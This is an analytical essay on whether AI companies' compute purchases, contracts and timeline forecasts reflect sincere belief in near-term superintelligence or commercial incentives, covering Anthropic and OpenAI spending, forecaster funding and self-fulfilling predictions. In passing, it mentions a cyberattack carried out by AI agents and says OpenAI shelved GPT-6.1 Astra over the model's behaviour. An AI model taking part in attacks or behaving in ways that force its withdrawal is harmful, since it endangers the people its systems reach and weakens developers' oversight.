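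Dwarkesh Patel objected that Anthropic was buying too little computing power even for the slowest of Amodei's timelines. Amodei answered that the industry was building about as much as those timelines implied. It was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts by 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. This is a reasonable answer about the industry, but Patel had asked about Anthropic, and most of that construction hadn't happened yet. Patel later suggested that someone who thought AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars could take the same position as Amodei. Amodei disagreed and predicted trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. Anthropic's purchases can't show how likely it thinks an early arrival is, because they fit a 40% chance about as well as a 10% chance.

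Anthropic's existing contracts could pay off without superintelligence. If the company spread $750 billion evenly over seven years, it would pay about $107 billion a year. If it needed $2 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing, it would have to bring in about $214 billion a year, roughly three times its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026. AI would have to become a much bigger business, but Mowshowitz calculates that revenue grew 45% in that quarter, which he considers disappointing. By contrast, only revenue from extremely capable AI could have covered an order for $1 trillion of computing a year starting in 2027.

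The headline totals also overstate how firmly companies have committed. InterCapital describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The firm commitment at any time is therefore about $3.75 billion, out of a possible $45 billion. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic as Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, so part of Amazon's investment may return to Amazon.

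AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, though Anthropic can leave the main ones if a supplier seriously breaches them. OpenAI has signed contracts worth $730.4 billion, but the cancellation terms for most of them are not public, so outsiders can't compare how much each company would lose if its forecast were wrong.

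How companies divide their spending on computing is more revealing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so about four-fifths of the total went to future models. Anthropic would not spend this way for long if it expected progress to stall, but it might do so only because it feared falling behind OpenAI.

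Sarma and colleagues accept that spending is circular evidence, because the companies that invest most also make the boldest forecasts. They still give capital investment their highest rating for robustness, which seems too generous given that they define robustness partly as independence.

### When the date or the plan moved

A better test of whether dates drive plans is whether the plans change when a date moves by years. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an advanced AI milestone went from 2028 to 2030 and then moved sharply earlier during 2026. He wanted to slow development the whole time, so the date did not determine his basic position, but it did affect the order of the steps. When his group expected more time, it proposed a treaty to delay superintelligence until 2040. Once it expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, it called for an industry pause first.

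In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July the figure had risen 43% to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI does not appear to have brought forward its March 2028 target for an automated researcher in those five months. Its projected cash burn improved despite the higher planned spending, so it probably expected more revenue. Demand for current products would explain the new plan at least as well as a new belief about superintelligence.

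Investors have not simply followed the forecasts either. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reported on 31 October that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target by $10 billion during a fall in AI shares. Soon afterwards, forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. Early dates may still help companies raise money, but this round suggests that market conditions can matter more.

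Among the heads of AI companies, Ilya Sutskever has been unusually explicit that his company's plan might change if superintelligence looks likely to arrive later. Nonprofits such as 80,000 Hours have most clearly reorganised around an expected date. They have no data centres to pay for and can change course easily.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can come true partly because people believe it. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The semiconductor industry planned around this pace, and each company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

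The same could happen with AI. Suppose a milestone needs 100 times today's computing power. If investors think it is close and computing power triples every year, developers reach it in 4.2 years. If investors are doubtful and computing power grows by 50% a year, developers reach it in 11.4 years. In either case, investors could later conclude that they had been right.

However, believing that the milestone is close can only bring it forward so far. If it needed 10,000 times as much computing power, the enthusiasts would wait 8.4 years, and their money might run out first. If it needs an idea that nobody has had, more chips may not help. Chipmakers following Moore's Law had a clearer goal, because they knew they had to make transistors smaller.

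Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Mowshowitz points out that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments limit the pace of progress. A warning that persuades them to do so will then look like a failed prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* that they were aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending the scenario, but they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. If that conversation changes what companies or governments do, the scenario will be less accurate.

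There is little direct evidence of how strong either effect has been. Amodei's September call to slow down cited rapid progress and a cyberattack by AI agents, so recent events may have persuaded him more than anyone's forecast did. Investment was already growing before *AI 2027* appeared. Measuring a forecast's effect would require knowing what investors and officials would have done without it.

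### Who pays forecasters, and who gives something up

Forecasters depend on the companies they study in ways that are easy to miss. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. They also warn that people with a stake in AI companies can try to move prediction markets, especially where few people trade.

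RAND paid for its review from its own income and charitable gifts, but the review relied on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for most of the first draft, which human researchers then checked and revised. METR depended on Anthropic for permission to see the data for its assessment.

A charitable funder that worries about AI may prefer forecasters who take early dates seriously. Coefficient Giving, for example, funded Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors and also pays for work to reduce AI risk. But her median of 2050 was later than many current forecasts, so the funding did not produce an especially alarming result. Forecasters and company staff also know one another and read the same arguments, which can lead many of them to make the same mistake even without pressure from funders.

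Sceptics have incentives too. Yann LeCun's new company, for example, has most to gain if language models fall short.

Employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to believe in it, so acts that cost them money are useful evidence of what they believe. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but he did not know that when he refused, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere.

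In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Leaving a company about to go public can be expensive, but departing employees usually keep the shares they have already earned. Resignations are also better evidence of how dangerous people think the work is than of when superintelligence will arrive. OpenAI gave up a product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision also concerned the model's behaviour rather than timelines.

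### What outsiders cannot see

Sincere belief and self-interest are hard to separate because each can lead to the other. People who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to found AI companies, join them and invest in them. Owning shares then gives them a financial reason to keep believing it. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei has acknowledged a similar tension between safety and commercial pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose, so even a record of its board meetings might not show a single motive.

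Internal forecasts would help more in distinguishing sincere belief from commercial motives. If a company privately budgeted for 2035 while its chief executive spoke of 2027, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. If its internal dates matched its public ones and its managers changed their budgets whenever those dates moved, sincere belief would be the better explanation. The companies don't publish their internal forecasts or most of the data behind them, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw.

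AI companies may not know how close they are to superintelligence. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it has happened (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*).
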